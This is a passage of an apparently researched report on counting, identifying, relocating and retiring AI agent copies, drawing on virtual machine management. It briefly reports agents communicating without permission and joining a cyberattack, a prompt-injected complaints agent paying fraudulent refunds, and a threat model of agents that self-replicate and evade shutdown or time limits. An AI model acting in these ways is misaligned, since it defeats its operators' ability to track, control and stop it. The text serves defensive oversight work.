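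An administrator who listed only the sessions calling a model or a tool at a given moment would have about a one in five chance of including the median session. Checking for processor use would find even fewer. Sreenivasa estimates that only 2 to 15 of every 1,000 reserved virtual machines were using a processor at any moment, because an agent spends nearly all its working time waiting for the model's replies.

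CISA warns in its guidance on *BOD 23-01* that an inactive machine can drop out of the software that manages it, so staff have to discover it again. For AI agents, Chang and colleagues suggest that platforms should report "waiting" as a separate state between running and finished. Their aim is to save memory, but the change would also help an inventory include paused copies, which a search for activity misses.

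### Recording copies when they start

The company could scan more often, but to be sure of finding every six-minute copy it would need to scan every six minutes, or 1,680 times a week. Even then, it would have only a 9% chance of catching a given 33-second conversation.

The software that starts a copy can instead write a record at that moment, listing the copy's design, owner, location and start time. The record remains after the copy ends, so the scan formula no longer applies. An administrator who reads the records once a week can find all 504,000 copies. CISA accepts this approach for the equipment its directive covers, allowing agencies to query logs or a cloud provider's interface as well as scan addresses.

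People cannot write these records by hand. At one minute per form, 3,000 starts an hour would keep 50 clerks busy. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue that if a person has to register each agent before it acts, people will skip the step or run their agents outside the system to avoid the delay. Both work for Aurite AI, which is developing software to control agents.

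A large platform can handle the number of records. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek uses to train its models by letting them work in sandboxes. One unit of the platform, with nearly 160 machines, handles about 3 million sandboxes a day and can create more than 5,000 a second. Every request to create a sandbox first goes to a service that checks who is asking and whether they have permission. The request also includes a time limit, after which the platform removes the sandbox if it has been abandoned.

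At most about 380,000 of these sandboxes run at once, and 125,000 start every hour, so by Little's law their average life is at most about three hours. A weekly scan would therefore find fewer than 2% of them. Keeping a 500-byte record of each one would take only 1.5 gigabytes a day. But DeepSeek controls this whole system and uses it for training and testing. An ordinary company's agents may be spread across several clouds, office software and employees' laptops, where no single service checks every start.

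To manage untracked virtual machines, Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed moving security and management into a layer of software beneath every virtual machine. Administrators could use this layer to count the machines, record who owned each one, and patch those in storage without starting them. The layer had to be on every computer to work fully. Recording AI agents when they are created has the same limitation, because it misses agents created on computers that don't keep the record.

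Records also let people count agents after an incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated without permission and took part in a cyberattack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used transcripts and agent messages that OpenAI had kept to estimate that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated, although some of the activity was missing from the records.

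### Comparing lists that disagree

To find copies that started outside the platform, a company can compare lists that it or its suppliers already keep for other purposes. Oswal and Cadeddu consider this comparison the hard part of discovery, because finding possible agents is easier than working out which ones matter. Their three sources are the code that defines an agent, the deployments that run it, and the credentials issued to it. A company can also check its model-usage logs, including the provider's bill, and its records of network traffic.

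Each list has gaps, so the useful information is in where the lists differ. A code search finds agents that nobody launched, but misses any that an employee built on a supplier's website. Credentials can remain valid long after an agent has stopped running. Usage logs cover only the accounts the company knows about. Traffic records can show that a laptop contacted a model provider, but not whether an agent or a person made the request.

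| Present in | Absent from | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Deployments | A design that nobody has launched |
| Credentials in use | Code | An agent built outside the company's usual process, or a stolen credential |
| Model-usage logs | Deployments | An employee running an agent with a company access key |
| Network traffic to a model provider | The company's accounts | An employee using a personal account |
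| Deployments | Model-usage logs | An idle copy, or one that uses a model on the company's own machines |

A company could compare its records to find the agent that a developer in its marketing department left running to watch competitors' prices. The usage log, broken down by access key, shows requests at three in the morning from a key that no registered deployment uses. The credential records show that the company issued the key to the developer, and the staff list shows that the developer left in March. Somebody can then ask the department whether it still wants the agent, and withdraw the key if it doesn't.

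Many discrepancies will be harmless. If a company finds 500 a week and each takes 20 minutes to investigate, the work needs four full-time employees. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest prioritizing running programs whose credentials appear nowhere in the code, which they consider a serious problem. They do not consider an agent that exists only in code a problem. They had written software to search for agents in this way but had not yet added it to their running system, and they do not report how many agents it finds or misses.

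Their system also refuses any request for an action that the company has not defined, such as issuing a gift card, and records the type of action. It keeps one entry per type so that an agent repeating a refused request does not fill the log. The company can see from the log what its agents tried to do, but not how many agents tried, and an agent that never asks for permission will not appear there.

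### Estimating the copies that are on no list

Comparing lists finds copies missing from some of them, but a copy may be missing from all of them. Biologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake, so they catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second group and see how many have marks. If a tenth of the second group have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the fish in the lake. This method, called capture-recapture, can be applied to lists of agents.

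Suppose the company's registry lists 900 copies that ran on Monday, its network records show 700, and 630 are on both. The registry contains 630 of the 700 copies in the network records, or 90%. If it also contains 90% of all copies, the total must be 900/0.9 = 1,000. In general, for lists of n₁ and n₂ copies with m in common, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 900 × 700 / 630 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 900 + 700 − 630 = 970 different copies, so about 30 of the estimated 1,000 are on neither. The registry misses 10% of copies and the network records miss 30%, so if the omissions are unrelated, 3% of copies are missing from both, which again gives about 30.

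With lists this long, chance alone would seldom change the estimated total by more than about 15. The greater risk is the assumption that being on one list makes a copy neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This may be wrong because agents that a company starts through its official platform are easy to register and detect, while those on employees' laptops may be hard to find by any method.

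Suppose there are 500 platform copies and 500 laptop copies. Each list contains 90% of the platform copies and 30% of the laptop copies, and within each group the two lists miss copies independently. Each list then has 450 + 150 = 600 copies, and 405 + 45 = 450 are on both. The formula gives a total of 600 × 600/450 = 800, although there are 1,000. The company would think that 50 copies were on neither list, when the true number is 250.

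Estimating the two groups separately would solve this problem. The estimate is 450 × 450/405 = 500 for the platform copies and 150 × 150/45 = 500 for the laptop copies. But the company has to know which kinds of copies differ in this way and which kind each listed copy is.

The error is worse when one list comes from the other. If the company had filled its network records by importing 700 entries from the registry, all 700 would be on both lists. The formula would then give 900 × 700/700 = 900, which is the length of the registry, and the company would conclude that the registry was complete, however many copies were missing from it.

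Estimating the total from the overlap between two lists gives too high a number when the lists mostly cover different places. Suppose there are 500 cloud copies and 500 laptop copies. One list contains 90% of the cloud copies and 10% of the laptop copies, and the other contains 10% of the cloud copies and 90% of the laptop copies. Each list has 500 copies, but if only 90 appear on both, the estimate is 500 × 500 / 90, or about 2,800, instead of 1,000.

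No formula can allow for copies that have no chance of being on either list. If another 500 copies were running on private computers that neither the registry nor the network records covered, the company would still have lists of 900 and 700 with 630 in common, and would still calculate a total of 1,000 instead of the true 1,500. The estimate of 30 missing copies therefore applies only to copies that at least one list could have included, and it is best read as a minimum if the lists tend to miss the same copies.

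Short-lived copies and poor matching cause further errors. The two lists must cover the same period, because two snapshots taken ten minutes apart would have no copies in common that run for only six minutes. The lists must also share an identifier so that the company can recognise the same copy on both. If staff failed to match 30 of the 630 copies on both lists, the estimated number on neither list would rise from 30 to 50.

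A direct test would not depend on whether the lists are independent. An auditor could start 100 harmless test copies the way employees do, including on laptops and with personal accounts, and count how many appear on at least one list. If only 60 do, the lists are missing a large share of copies like these. The auditor would still have to guess how employees run unregistered agents.

### What each party can see

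The lists belong to different parties, and what each party can see depends mainly on where the agent and its model run.

| Party | Copy on a provider's agent service | Copy on a rented cloud machine, using a hosted model | Copy and open-weight model on an employee's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying company | Sessions and usage on its own accounts | Deployments, credentials, traffic and usage on its own accounts | Usually nothing, unless the copy uses the company's network or credentials |
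| Model provider | The session's start, history and end | Requests and tokens, but not the whole agent | Nothing |
| Cloud host | The provider's machines, if it rents them | The machine and its network connections | Nothing |
| Outsiders | What the agent sends or publishes | The same, and any address open to the internet | The same, and any address open to the internet |

The deploying company has the most lists to compare when it rents the machine itself. If an employee uses a personal account with a provider's agent service, the provider may have a complete record while the company has, at most, a record of some network traffic.

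Outsiders can learn something from open-source intelligence, the collection and analysis of publicly available information. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 experts about using it to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. They list 12 kinds of evidence. The kinds they rate as easiest to collect include conversations that users post online, public code that contains leaked access keys, purchasing records, and databases of AI incidents.

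This evidence can reveal that an agent exists, but it rarely shows how many copies are running. People can also imitate some of the signs. Bollinger and colleagues give a low value to days of unbroken activity because it is easy to fake.

Bollinger and colleagues have more confidence in network traffic to the companies that host models, since the most capable agents need a model for every step and relatively few providers run such models. They call this the "inference chokepoint". But an outsider cannot normally watch the traffic between a company and its provider. They say that cloud providers and sellers of model access can see it, and they recommend arrangements for sharing the data with independent monitors. They also say that detecting agents that copy themselves across machines is difficult from outside, but much more feasible with a regulator's access.

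Their proposals aim to find dangerous agents, so a monitor might succeed without counting ordinary ones. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested the methods on a confirmed case of lost control. The methods become weaker as agents move from the cloud to private machines that run their own models, where an outsider may learn about an agent only when it contacts somebody.

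## Telling copies apart when they are cloned and moved

A company can match a copy across its lists only if the copy has the same identifier on every list and no other copy has that identifier. Cloning can give several copies the same identifier, and a copy that is moved can end up with more than one. Companies had both problems with virtual machines.

### Clones with the same keys

When the administrator of the online shop copied its virtual machine nine times, every copy had the original's host name, passwords and cryptographic keys. A server normally proves its identity with a private key that no other machine has. If ten machines have the key, all ten pass the check. A thief who steals the key from the least protected machine, perhaps a demonstration copy on a salesperson's laptop, can pose as the shop.

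Network addresses give little help in telling clones apart. Garfinkel and Rosenblum point out that several virtual machines often share one physical host, so an administrator who shuts off a network port to isolate an infected machine may also disconnect healthy ones.

Clones can even reveal a private key that nobody has stolen. Some signature schemes, including the US government's Digital Signature Standard, need a fresh random number for every signature. Suppose somebody takes a snapshot just after a machine has chosen this number and then resumes the snapshot twice. The two clones may sign different messages with the same number. Each signature contains a value *s*, calculated as follows:

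s = (h + xr) / k (mod q)

Here *h* is a digest of the message, *x* the private key, *k* the random number, *r* a published value that depends on *k*, and *q* a public prime number. Because both signatures have the same *k* and *r*, anyone who has them can solve for *k* and then for the private key:

k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂) and x = (s₁k − h₁) / r (mod q)

Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed that the software layer beneath the virtual machines should give each new copy its own host name and keys. This layer would also supply random numbers and notify a machine after a restart so that the machine could replace any keys in use. Agent platforms that restore every session from one snapshot, as AWS's newer platform does, need similar precautions.

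### Ten copies behind one account

Copying an agent design usually also copies its login details. Suppose ten copies of the complaints agent pay refunds through one service account. In an hour, nine of them pay five refunds each. The tenth, which a fraudster has manipulated with instructions hidden in a message, pays 40. The payment log shows 85 refunds from a single account, or 8.5 per copy, which might look like normal heavy demand. If the log also recorded which copy made each payment, it would show the tenth paying refunds at eight times the rate of the others.

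Most other common identifiers are no more precise. Chan and colleagues explain that an access token for an online service usually identifies a user or a device, while user accounts only separate one user's AI systems from another's. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds that a token works for only one service. If an agent books a flight and a hotel, the airline and the hotel receive unrelated tokens, and neither shows which agent started a sub-agent.

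The platform running the copies often has the missing information. Anthropic and AWS give every session its own identifier, and the retail group's software could attach it to each refund request. This would take little work, but the payment system would have to store the identifier, and its operators would need some reason to trust it.

### An identifier that others can check

Chan and colleagues' 2024 proposal gives each instance an ID made up of a unique identifier and a set of attributes. The attributes might include the system's documentation, past incidents involving the instance, and links to any instances it has started. A clone would get its own identifier and a link to the original.

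Suppose the payment system receives a refund request with the ID of copy 7. An attacker could try to alter the ID in transit, but the encryption on ordinary web connections prevents this. An attacker could also invent an ID, so the platform that issues IDs should sign them. Chan and colleagues warn that a request could also carry a genuine ID but come from a different instance. Cloning an agent together with its ID would produce the same result by accident. To prevent it, the platform has to tie the ID to each request, for example by signing the two together. It must do this outside the copy, so that cloning the copy doesn't also duplicate the signing key.

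The recipient also has to trust whoever issued the ID and know how to read it. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues say that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. A company can quickly make its own payment system recognise the IDs, but it cannot force thousands of suppliers and websites to do so.

### Short-lived credentials and named owners

Workload identity is a way of giving a running program access without storing a password in it. For an agent, it could work as follows:

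1. The copy starts without a password or key.
2. It asks a credential service on its host for access.
3. The service checks with the operating system or the agent platform which program is asking and where it is running.
4. If the answer matches an approved entry, the service issues a credential that expires in, say, ten minutes.
5. The copy asks again before the credential expires, and the service repeats the check.

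If somebody clones this copy onto an unapproved machine, the clone can use the credential for at most ten minutes. A clone with a stored password could keep using it until somebody changed it, which might take a year. For agents in production, Microsoft recommends certificates or managed identities, which avoid stored secrets. It would limit stored secrets to early development and testing.

These credentials often identify the program rather than the individual copy. Microsoft advises customers to create one identity for each "logical agent" and no more for its replicas: "Scale-out is a runtime concern, not an identity concern." That makes sense for permissions, since every copy of the complaints agent needs the same ones. But the payment log then shows every copy as the same actor again, unless it also records the session.

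Microsoft supports short-lived identities that a platform creates for one task and deletes afterwards, so a company could give each copy its own. This may be difficult on a large scale, because Microsoft limits some outside platforms to 250 agent identities per blueprint, and the complaints agent alone has 600 copies running at peak. Microsoft also warns that a request can fail if it depends on an identity or blueprint created moments earlier, and tells developers to retry. For most companies, it would be simpler to use one shared identity for permissions and the session identifier for tracing.

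In Microsoft's system, the blueprint holds the credentials for every identity created from it, so a thief who obtains them may be able to act as any of those agents. The five sales assistants in Microsoft's example would have separate log entries, but a single theft could expose all five. Microsoft therefore recommends separate blueprints for agents that do not already share a runtime, secrets, files and a network.

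None of this identifies a person. The 2025 paper uses "identity binding" to mean verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. The link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers disclose customers' details in criminal investigations.

Microsoft requires every agent identity to have a sponsor from the moment it is created, but an agent that a developer registers as an ordinary application gets an identity without one. Copies that agents start themselves also need an ownership rule. The simplest rule is for each new copy to inherit its parent's owner, since otherwise the seventeen copies in the household story would start without one. A team is a safer owner than an individual because the record remains correct when somebody leaves.

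### What agent registries list

A registry could list identifiers, owners and permissions in one place. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five approaches, most of which are meant to help people and agents find a suitable service. That purpose affects what they record, because a customer looking for a translation agent wants to know that it exists and where to reach it, not how many copies are running.

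The MCP Registry is a central list of servers that offer tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A publisher logs in through the software-sharing site GitHub, proves control of any web domain used in the server's name, and submits a description. Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol announced by Google, does not need a central list. An agent's operator posts an "agent card" at a standard web address to describe what the agent can do and how to log in. If the retail group published a card for its complaints agent, that one card would represent all 600 copies.

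Distributed registries spread the records across many servers. In the AGNTCY directory, each record has an address calculated from its contents, called a digest. Changing a single character changes the digest, so users can be sure they get the exact version they requested. But identical files have the same digest wherever they are stored, so a digest can be used to identify a design but not to count its copies. The NANDA Index instead keeps a signed record of 120 bytes or less for each named agent. The record points to details stored elsewhere, which can change without a new entry in the index. The credentials that support those details often last less than five minutes.

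In *AgentHub*, Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype catalogue of published agents. It keeps a permanent log of whether each version is active, retired or revoked, so that searches do not return outdated versions as if they were healthy. They think running agents will probably need separate directory services.

Microsoft has two overlapping lists of agents. Entra, its directory of accounts and permissions, shows agents that have an Entra identity, while Agent 365 is supposed to also include agents without one. Microsoft is making Agent 365 the single registry after customers complained about having to look in several places. Some older blueprints may not appear in Agent 365 until somebody registers them, so agents with an Entra identity can be missing from it.

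| Registry | Type | What one entry describes | Does it list running copies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Central | A server that offers tools | No |
| A2A agent cards | Self-published | An agent service at one web address | No |
| AGNTCY directory | Distributed | One version of an agent's description | No |
| NANDA Index | Distributed | A named agent | Only if each copy has its own name |
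| AgentHub | Central prototype | A published version of a design | No |
| Entra Agent ID | Company directory | An identity, which replicas usually share | Only if each copy has its own identity |
| Agent 365 | Company inventory | Usually a design or deployment | Not normally |

All of these registries depend on a person or platform registering the agent. An agent that an employee runs on a laptop with a personal account appears in none of them, and if it uses the employee's own login, its actions look like the employee's. Websites could demand an ID from every agent, but Chan and colleagues note that this is difficult for sites that also serve ordinary programs, which have no such IDs. An agent without an ID could pass as one of these programs. The 2024 paper recommends that services continue to admit agents without IDs, though a payment service might limit how fast they can make transactions.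 Such limits would prompt owners who had merely neglected to register their agents to do so, but probably not owners who wanted to avoid notice.

### Every host a virtual machine has used

Moving a virtual machine to a new host gives its owner another computer to trust. A physical server's security depends on its own hardware and software, but a virtual machine's also depends on every host where it has run, because anyone who controlled one of them could have altered the machine or read its memory. Garfinkel and Rosenblum give the example of a compromised file server, whose attacker may have planted a back door in any virtual machine stored there. Somebody then has to work out which machines were exposed and who has copied them since. Passwords and keys may also remain on old hosts long after a machine has moved.

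Moves and clones quickly increase the number of virtual machines that need checking after an attack. Suppose a host runs 27 virtual machines at a time, as in SAP's cloud, and each stays for a week. If an attacker controls the host for four weeks, the 27 machines already there and about 108 later arrivals are exposed, or about 135 in all. If users have since cloned each one once, about 270 need checking. A company can list them if it has a record of every move, but otherwise it may have to check every virtual machine it runs.

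Software licences gave companies a financial reason to care about where a virtual machine might move. Oracle, which sells database software, charges for many products by the processor. Under the February 2022 version of its partitioning policy (Oracle, 2014), certain ways of dividing a server limit the number of licences required, but VMware's does not. For one IBM system that moves running machines between servers, the policy requires licences for every core on both the source and the destination. The rule for containers is even stricter, because a host needs a licence once it has downloaded a container image containing Oracle software, even if no one starts the container.

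Oracle's partitioning policy contains no general rule that customers must pay for every host a virtual machine could reach, although companies often describe it that way. Redress Compliance's *The Oracle partitioning policy in 2026* (2026), which confirms that the 2022 version is still current, attributes the rule to the practice of Oracle's auditors. They claim licences for a single cluster under early versions of VMware's software, and for all linked clusters under newer versions, which can move machines between clusters. In one worked example, a customer who can confine Oracle's database to two hosts needs 48 licences, at a list price of $2.28 million. If the auditors count all 14 hosts, the customer needs 336, at $15.96 million.

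Redress Compliance sells advice to Oracle's customers, so it benefits from making the dispute look expensive. Oracle also says the policy is educational and not part of any contract. But Oracle applies similar reasoning to its own hypervisor. If 50 virtual machines running its software can move freely within a pool of 32 servers, the customer has to license all 32. With 20 machines, the customer licenses the 20 largest servers, because the machines can't occupy more than 20 at once.

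This method counts possible locations, so a company cannot use it to find out how many machines it has or who owns them. It does show how widely the company would have to search for stray copies. If the retail group allows an agent to run in any of 14 cloud accounts, it has to check all 14, even if the agent has only ever used two. Redress Compliance reports that customers reduced Oracle's claims only with system-generated records, such as settings that prevented a machine from moving, and that assurances about what they had intended made no difference.

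### What can move when an agent moves

A virtual machine moves as one package, but the parts of an agent can move separately.

The session and its memory make an agent the same copy after a move. They may be only a few dozen kilobytes of text, so they are as easy to duplicate as to send. If the original keeps running after the move, the result is a clone.

An agent's tool environment, the sandbox or folder where it works, may contain half-finished files, browser logins and access keys. Moving it creates the same problems as moving a virtual machine, including secrets left on the old host. Moving only the sandbox doesn't change the number of copies, but it makes any list of agents by machine wrong.

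A company can switch a session from one provider's model to another's without moving the history or the sandbox. The number of copies stays the same, but the new provider records the usage from then on. Safety tests done with the old model may no longer apply to the agent, even though its name and owner are the same.

Copying an open-weight model's files to another computer does not move any agent. The files may sit on a disk for months, like a virtual machine image that nobody has started. But they allow somebody to start copies there without the original developer's knowledge.

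### One session moves from a laptop to the cloud

Suppose a buyer at the retail group uses an agent on a laptop to negotiate prices with suppliers by email. On Friday evening, the buyer wants it to continue over the weekend, so they export the conversation, upload it to a cloud agent service with a folder of price lists, give the service access to the mailbox, and start a session there.

| Record | Before the move | After the move | Does it still lead to the agent? |
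|---|---|---|---|
| Process number | Assigned by the laptop | None on the laptop | No |
| Network address | The laptop's | A cloud address, perhaps shared | No |
| Session identifier | Assigned by the laptop's software | A new one from the cloud service | Only if somebody links the two |
| Device inventory | The laptop, under the buyer's name | The same entry | No |
| Model usage | On the company's access key | On the cloud service's account | Only if the company can get that account's records |
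| Mailbox login | The buyer's password or token | A new token for the service | Yes, if the token's record names the service |
| Emails to suppliers | From the buyer's mailbox | From the same mailbox | Yes, but they look like the buyer's own |

The suppliers notice nothing, because the mailbox is the same. Inside the company, most of the technical records stop or point to the wrong place. The device inventory is the most misleading, because its entry for the laptop is still correct but doesn't show that the agent has moved. The agent's owner is also harder to find. While the agent was on the laptop, anyone could assume it belonged to the laptop's user, but in the cloud somebody has to record who owns it.

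The buyer may also have made a clone by mistake. Closing the laptop only pauses the old session, which could resume on Monday morning with Friday's history and accept a price the cloud copy had rejected on Saturday. Live migration of a virtual machine avoids this by deleting the original, but export and upload leave the original in place unless somebody adds a step to delete it. The cloud service would have to record the old session's identifier as the predecessor of the new one, and the company would have to withdraw the laptop's access and make sure the old session could not resume.

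### Mobile agents around 2000

Engineers worked on this problem long before language models. Around 2000, the term "software agent" meant a program that exchanged messages with other agents and could sometimes move between computers. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a group of companies and universities, wrote standards for these agents, and a widely used platform called JADE implemented FIPA's model.

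FIPA's agent management specification (2000) required every agent to have at least one owner. Each platform had one management system, which indexed all the agents currently on the platform, and an agent had to register with it to get a valid identifier. FIPA compared this index to white pages. It compared a separate directory, where agents could choose to advertise their services, to yellow pages. Most of today's agent registries are like that optional directory, but a company trying to count its copies needs an index of every agent.

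A JADE agent registers its identifier before it becomes active, according to *Agents*, a set of course notes from San Jose State University. A program can clone an agent with a single command, but JADE's *AgentController*, part of the platform's documentation, requires it to supply a destination and a new name, so the clone does not inherit the original's name.

A companion specification on mobility, also by FIPA (2000), separated an agent's code from its authority. In the fuller of its two procedures, the agent sends its code and possibly its state to the new platform. It transfers its identity and authority only after confirming that the new agent exists. If the destination already has an agent of that name, the move fails with an error. Under this procedure, the buyer's laptop agent would keep the right to email suppliers until the cloud copy was ready and then transfer that right, so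 the two would never have it at the same time.

Khalid, Tahir and Bloodsworth (2020), in *Persistent And Scalable JADE*, built something close to the laptop-and-cloud case, with one JADE platform on a local machine and another in Amazon's cloud. Every working agent had a clone on the other platform and sent it a stream of updates. If either failed, the system used the other's information to recreate it. Counting every agent in this system would give twice the number doing the work. If the connection was lost while both agents were still running, the system might also create a duplicate of an agent that had never failed.

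The old standards show that a platform can let agents clone themselves and move while still keeping a register of them. They do not show how well companies kept such registers. They also had gaps that would matter more today. The mobility specification left security for a later version. A platform could give a departed agent's identifier to a new one, so an entry in an old log might appear to refer to the wrong agent. An agent that never joined a platform did not appear in the white pages, just as an unregistered agent does not appear in Agent 365.

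### Checking the host and limiting where copies run

If trust in a copy depends on its host, a process called attestation can verify what the host is running. A chip in the host measures the software as it loads and signs the measurements. Another computer compares them with an approved list and releases keys or data only if they match. Garfinkel and Rosenblum suggested such hardware in 2005 as a way to enforce limits on where virtual machines could go, such as keeping sensitive machines off removable disks or restricting them to certain hosts.

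An agent needs a broader check, because its behaviour also depends on its model, tools and any additional training. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that measures these parts and combines the results into one signed identity. Omega runs agents inside confidential virtual machines, whose memory the cloud operator cannot read, and records their actions in a log designed to reveal tampering.

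Giving each agent its own confidential machine would be slow. Bodea and colleagues found that such a machine took about 18 seconds to start, more than half as long as the 33-second customer-service conversation that Sreenivasa measured. At 3,000 starts an hour, Little's law implies that an average of 15 machines would be starting at any moment. A host can run only about 500 of these machines, so the retail group's 2,400 copies would need at least five hosts. Omega avoids most of this overhead by putting many agents in one machine, with barriers between them, and by repeating only the measurements that can change.

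Attestation has limits even when it works. Omega does not protect against physical attacks on the hardware or side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. It also assumes that a component will behave as expected after passing the check. The complaints agent that paid 40 fraudulent refunds would have passed, because the fraudster changed its instructions through a customer's message without changing its software. Two copies built from the same parts should also produce the same measurements, so each still needs its own identifier.

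Limits on where agents can run are easier to introduce. A company can make credentials valid only on approved hosts, so that a copy elsewhere couldn't pay refunds or read the order database. But these limits reduce flexibility. Redress Compliance notes that customers who tie virtual machines to particular processors to satisfy Oracle give up live migration, so they need a planned outage or a licensed standby to maintain a host. Similarly, if a company confined its agents to one cloud region, it couldn't move them to another if that region failed.

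These limits protect credentials and sandboxes better than they protect the session. Anyone who can read a conversation history can paste it into another service and start a copy there. That copy would lack access to the company's systems, but it would contain everything in the history, including the lowest price a supplier had offered.

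## Stopping and retiring every copy

Because a conversation history is enough to start an agent again, ending the running program does not fully retire it. A copy is retired once it has ended, somebody has revoked its credentials and dealt with its saved states, and a record of these steps remains. Suppose the retail group tries to retire the agent that a marketing developer left watching competitors' prices, but misses one part:

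| Part missed | What remains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the copy | A running agent | Staff delete its registry entry, and it keeps collecting prices without appearing on any list |
| Revoking its credentials | A working access key | Somebody finds the key in an old folder and uses it under the retired agent's name |
| Dealing with its saved states | Snapshots, conversations and memory files | A technician restores a backup, and the agent resumes where it left off |
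| Keeping a record | Nothing | A competitor complains about the agent's visits to its website, and nobody can say who ran it or when it stopped |

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, many agents remain after their intended use ends and keep their permissions and credentials, a problem it calls "retirement debt". *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) describes the same problem in hospitals.

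Saved states are easy to miss because they can preserve things that somebody has already deleted. Garfinkel and Rosenblum warned that a program in a virtual machine may erase a password or a medical document while an earlier snapshot still contains it. If staff remove a customer's address from an agent's memory on Friday, Thursday's saved state still has it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum suggested encryption as a partial remedy. If the group encrypts all of an agent's saved states with one key, it can destroy the key to make them all unreadable, including any it has forgotten. Destroying the key won't help if somebody has already exported the history as plain text.

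### Orphans

An orphan is a copy that keeps running after the person, process or parent agent responsible for it has gone. Virtual machines often become orphans when a project ends or an employee leaves. ENERGY STAR's *Identify and remove unused servers*, a page from the US government's energy-efficiency programme, explains that monitoring tools can overlook unused servers because they focus on availability and performance. Koomey adds that forgotten servers probably lack the latest security patches.

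A sub-agent can become an orphan in the middle of a task. Suppose a supervisor agent starts 20 sub-agents to email customers about a recalled heater, and each sends one email a minute. A manager notices that the emails promise the wrong refund and stops the supervisor. The supervisor's status changes to "stopped", but the sub-agents together keep sending 1,200 wrong emails an hour. Reid and colleagues call this failure "unauthorised sub-agent instances" and attribute it to gaps in how a company manages its agents' identities and lifecycles. It can happen only where agents can start other agents.

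### Recursive shutdown, time limits and population caps

Reid and colleagues propose three controls. The first is recursive shutdown, in which a supervisor that receives a stop order passes it to its sub-agents, and they pass it to theirs. To do this safely, the supervisor should stop creating sub-agents, send the order, and shut down only after they have all confirmed. Reid and colleagues treat shutdown as a core capability of the supervising agent, but building it into the harness or the platform would be safer, since the company may be stopping the supervisor because it ignores instructions.

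When agents pass a stop order down from one to the next, one failed agent can leave many copies running. In the earlier example, where each agent starts ten more for three rounds, the first supervisor has 1,110 copies below it. If one of the first ten has crashed, the order never reaches the 110 copies beneath it.

Occasional message losses also accumulate from one level to the next. If a share *q* of messages is lost at random, a copy *d* levels down receives the order with probability (1 − *q*)^*d*. When *q* is 1%, the order reaches 99% of the first level, 98% of the second and 97% of the third, and misses about 32 copies in total. If the platform sent the order directly to all 1,110 copies, only about 11 would miss it, but the platform would need a list of every copy.

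Recursive shutdown does nothing if the supervisor crashes, because there is no order to pass on. Sub-agents could check every minute that their supervisor is running and shut down if they got no answer, though a short network fault might then shut down hundreds of healthy copies. Even a successful shutdown interrupts unfinished work. If a sub-agent has paid a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded, another copy may pay it again.

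The platform can set a time limit for each copy when it starts and shut the copy down when the time runs out. This requires neither a message from the supervisor nor a list of copies. With a 30-minute limit, the 20 email agents could have sent at most 600 wrong emails after the manager stopped their supervisor. But a copy that needs three hours to check a month's stock records could not finish under a one-hour limit unless it could save its progress or somebody could grant it more time.

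A copy could get around its time limit by starting another agent just before its deadline, so any agent it starts should have a deadline no later than its own. The clock has to keep running while a copy is paused, and the copy must not be able to change its own deadline.

A population cap, which limits how many sub-agents can run at once, limits how many orphans can build up but doesn't end any. The platform has to keep the count, because a supervisor that crashes may lose its own. If each supervisor may run 20 sub-agents, five such crashes can leave 100 orphans, and the restarted supervisor can still start 20 more. A platform-wide cap of 100 would block those 20, but the orphans could then take up the places that new work needs.

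These controls don't apply to copies running outside the platform. Reid and colleagues discuss an extreme case in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. Copies that a company thought it had retired would then keep acting, and others could still trace their actions to the company. Limits on resources and spending might contain the problem, but Reid and colleagues place it near the limit of what a deploying company can control.

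### Revoking access without a list

Revoking a credential affects every copy that uses it, including unlisted copies. Oswal and Cadeddu describe two ways to do this. The company can stop reissuing credentials that last only minutes. It can also use a kill switch, a setting that the control system checks before authorising any action, so it takes effect on each copy's next action.

Even a few minutes' delay in stopping an agent's copies can matter. Suppose the copies together pay 1,000 refunds an hour, and their credentials last ten minutes and expire at evenly spread times. The copies can still pay about 80 refunds after the company stops reissuing the credentials, but none after it turns on the kill switch.

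However, every action has to wait for the check, and Oswal and Cadeddu note that operators hesitate to use a slow kill switch. Their system also refuses all actions if the check fails, so a half-hour fault would block every legitimate refund for half an hour. A system that allowed actions during a fault would avoid this, but the company couldn't stop a faulty agent until somebody repaired the check.

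The copy keeps running after revocation, but its refused requests are useful, because they can reveal copies that are missing from every list.

A credential that other organisations accept is harder to revoke. Reid and colleagues explain that without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check the credential, no one can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Short-lived credentials reduce the problem but are a poor fit for long-running agents. An agent that worked for a week on ten-minute credentials would have to renew them about 1,000 times, and any failed renewal could interrupt its work.

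### What a restored copy brings back

Rollback means returning a machine or an agent to an earlier saved state. If an administrator patches a virtual machine and disables a former employee's account on Tuesday, restoring Monday's snapshot removes the patch and lets the former employee log in again. Garfinkel and Rosenblum add that rollback can restore old firewall settings, retired encryption keys and deleted viruses.

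Rolling a virtual machine back to an earlier state does not erase what other people have learned since then. Garfinkel and Rosenblum cite S/KEY, a login system that sends passwords over the network unencrypted but accepts each one only once. After a rollback, the machine will again accept passwords that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

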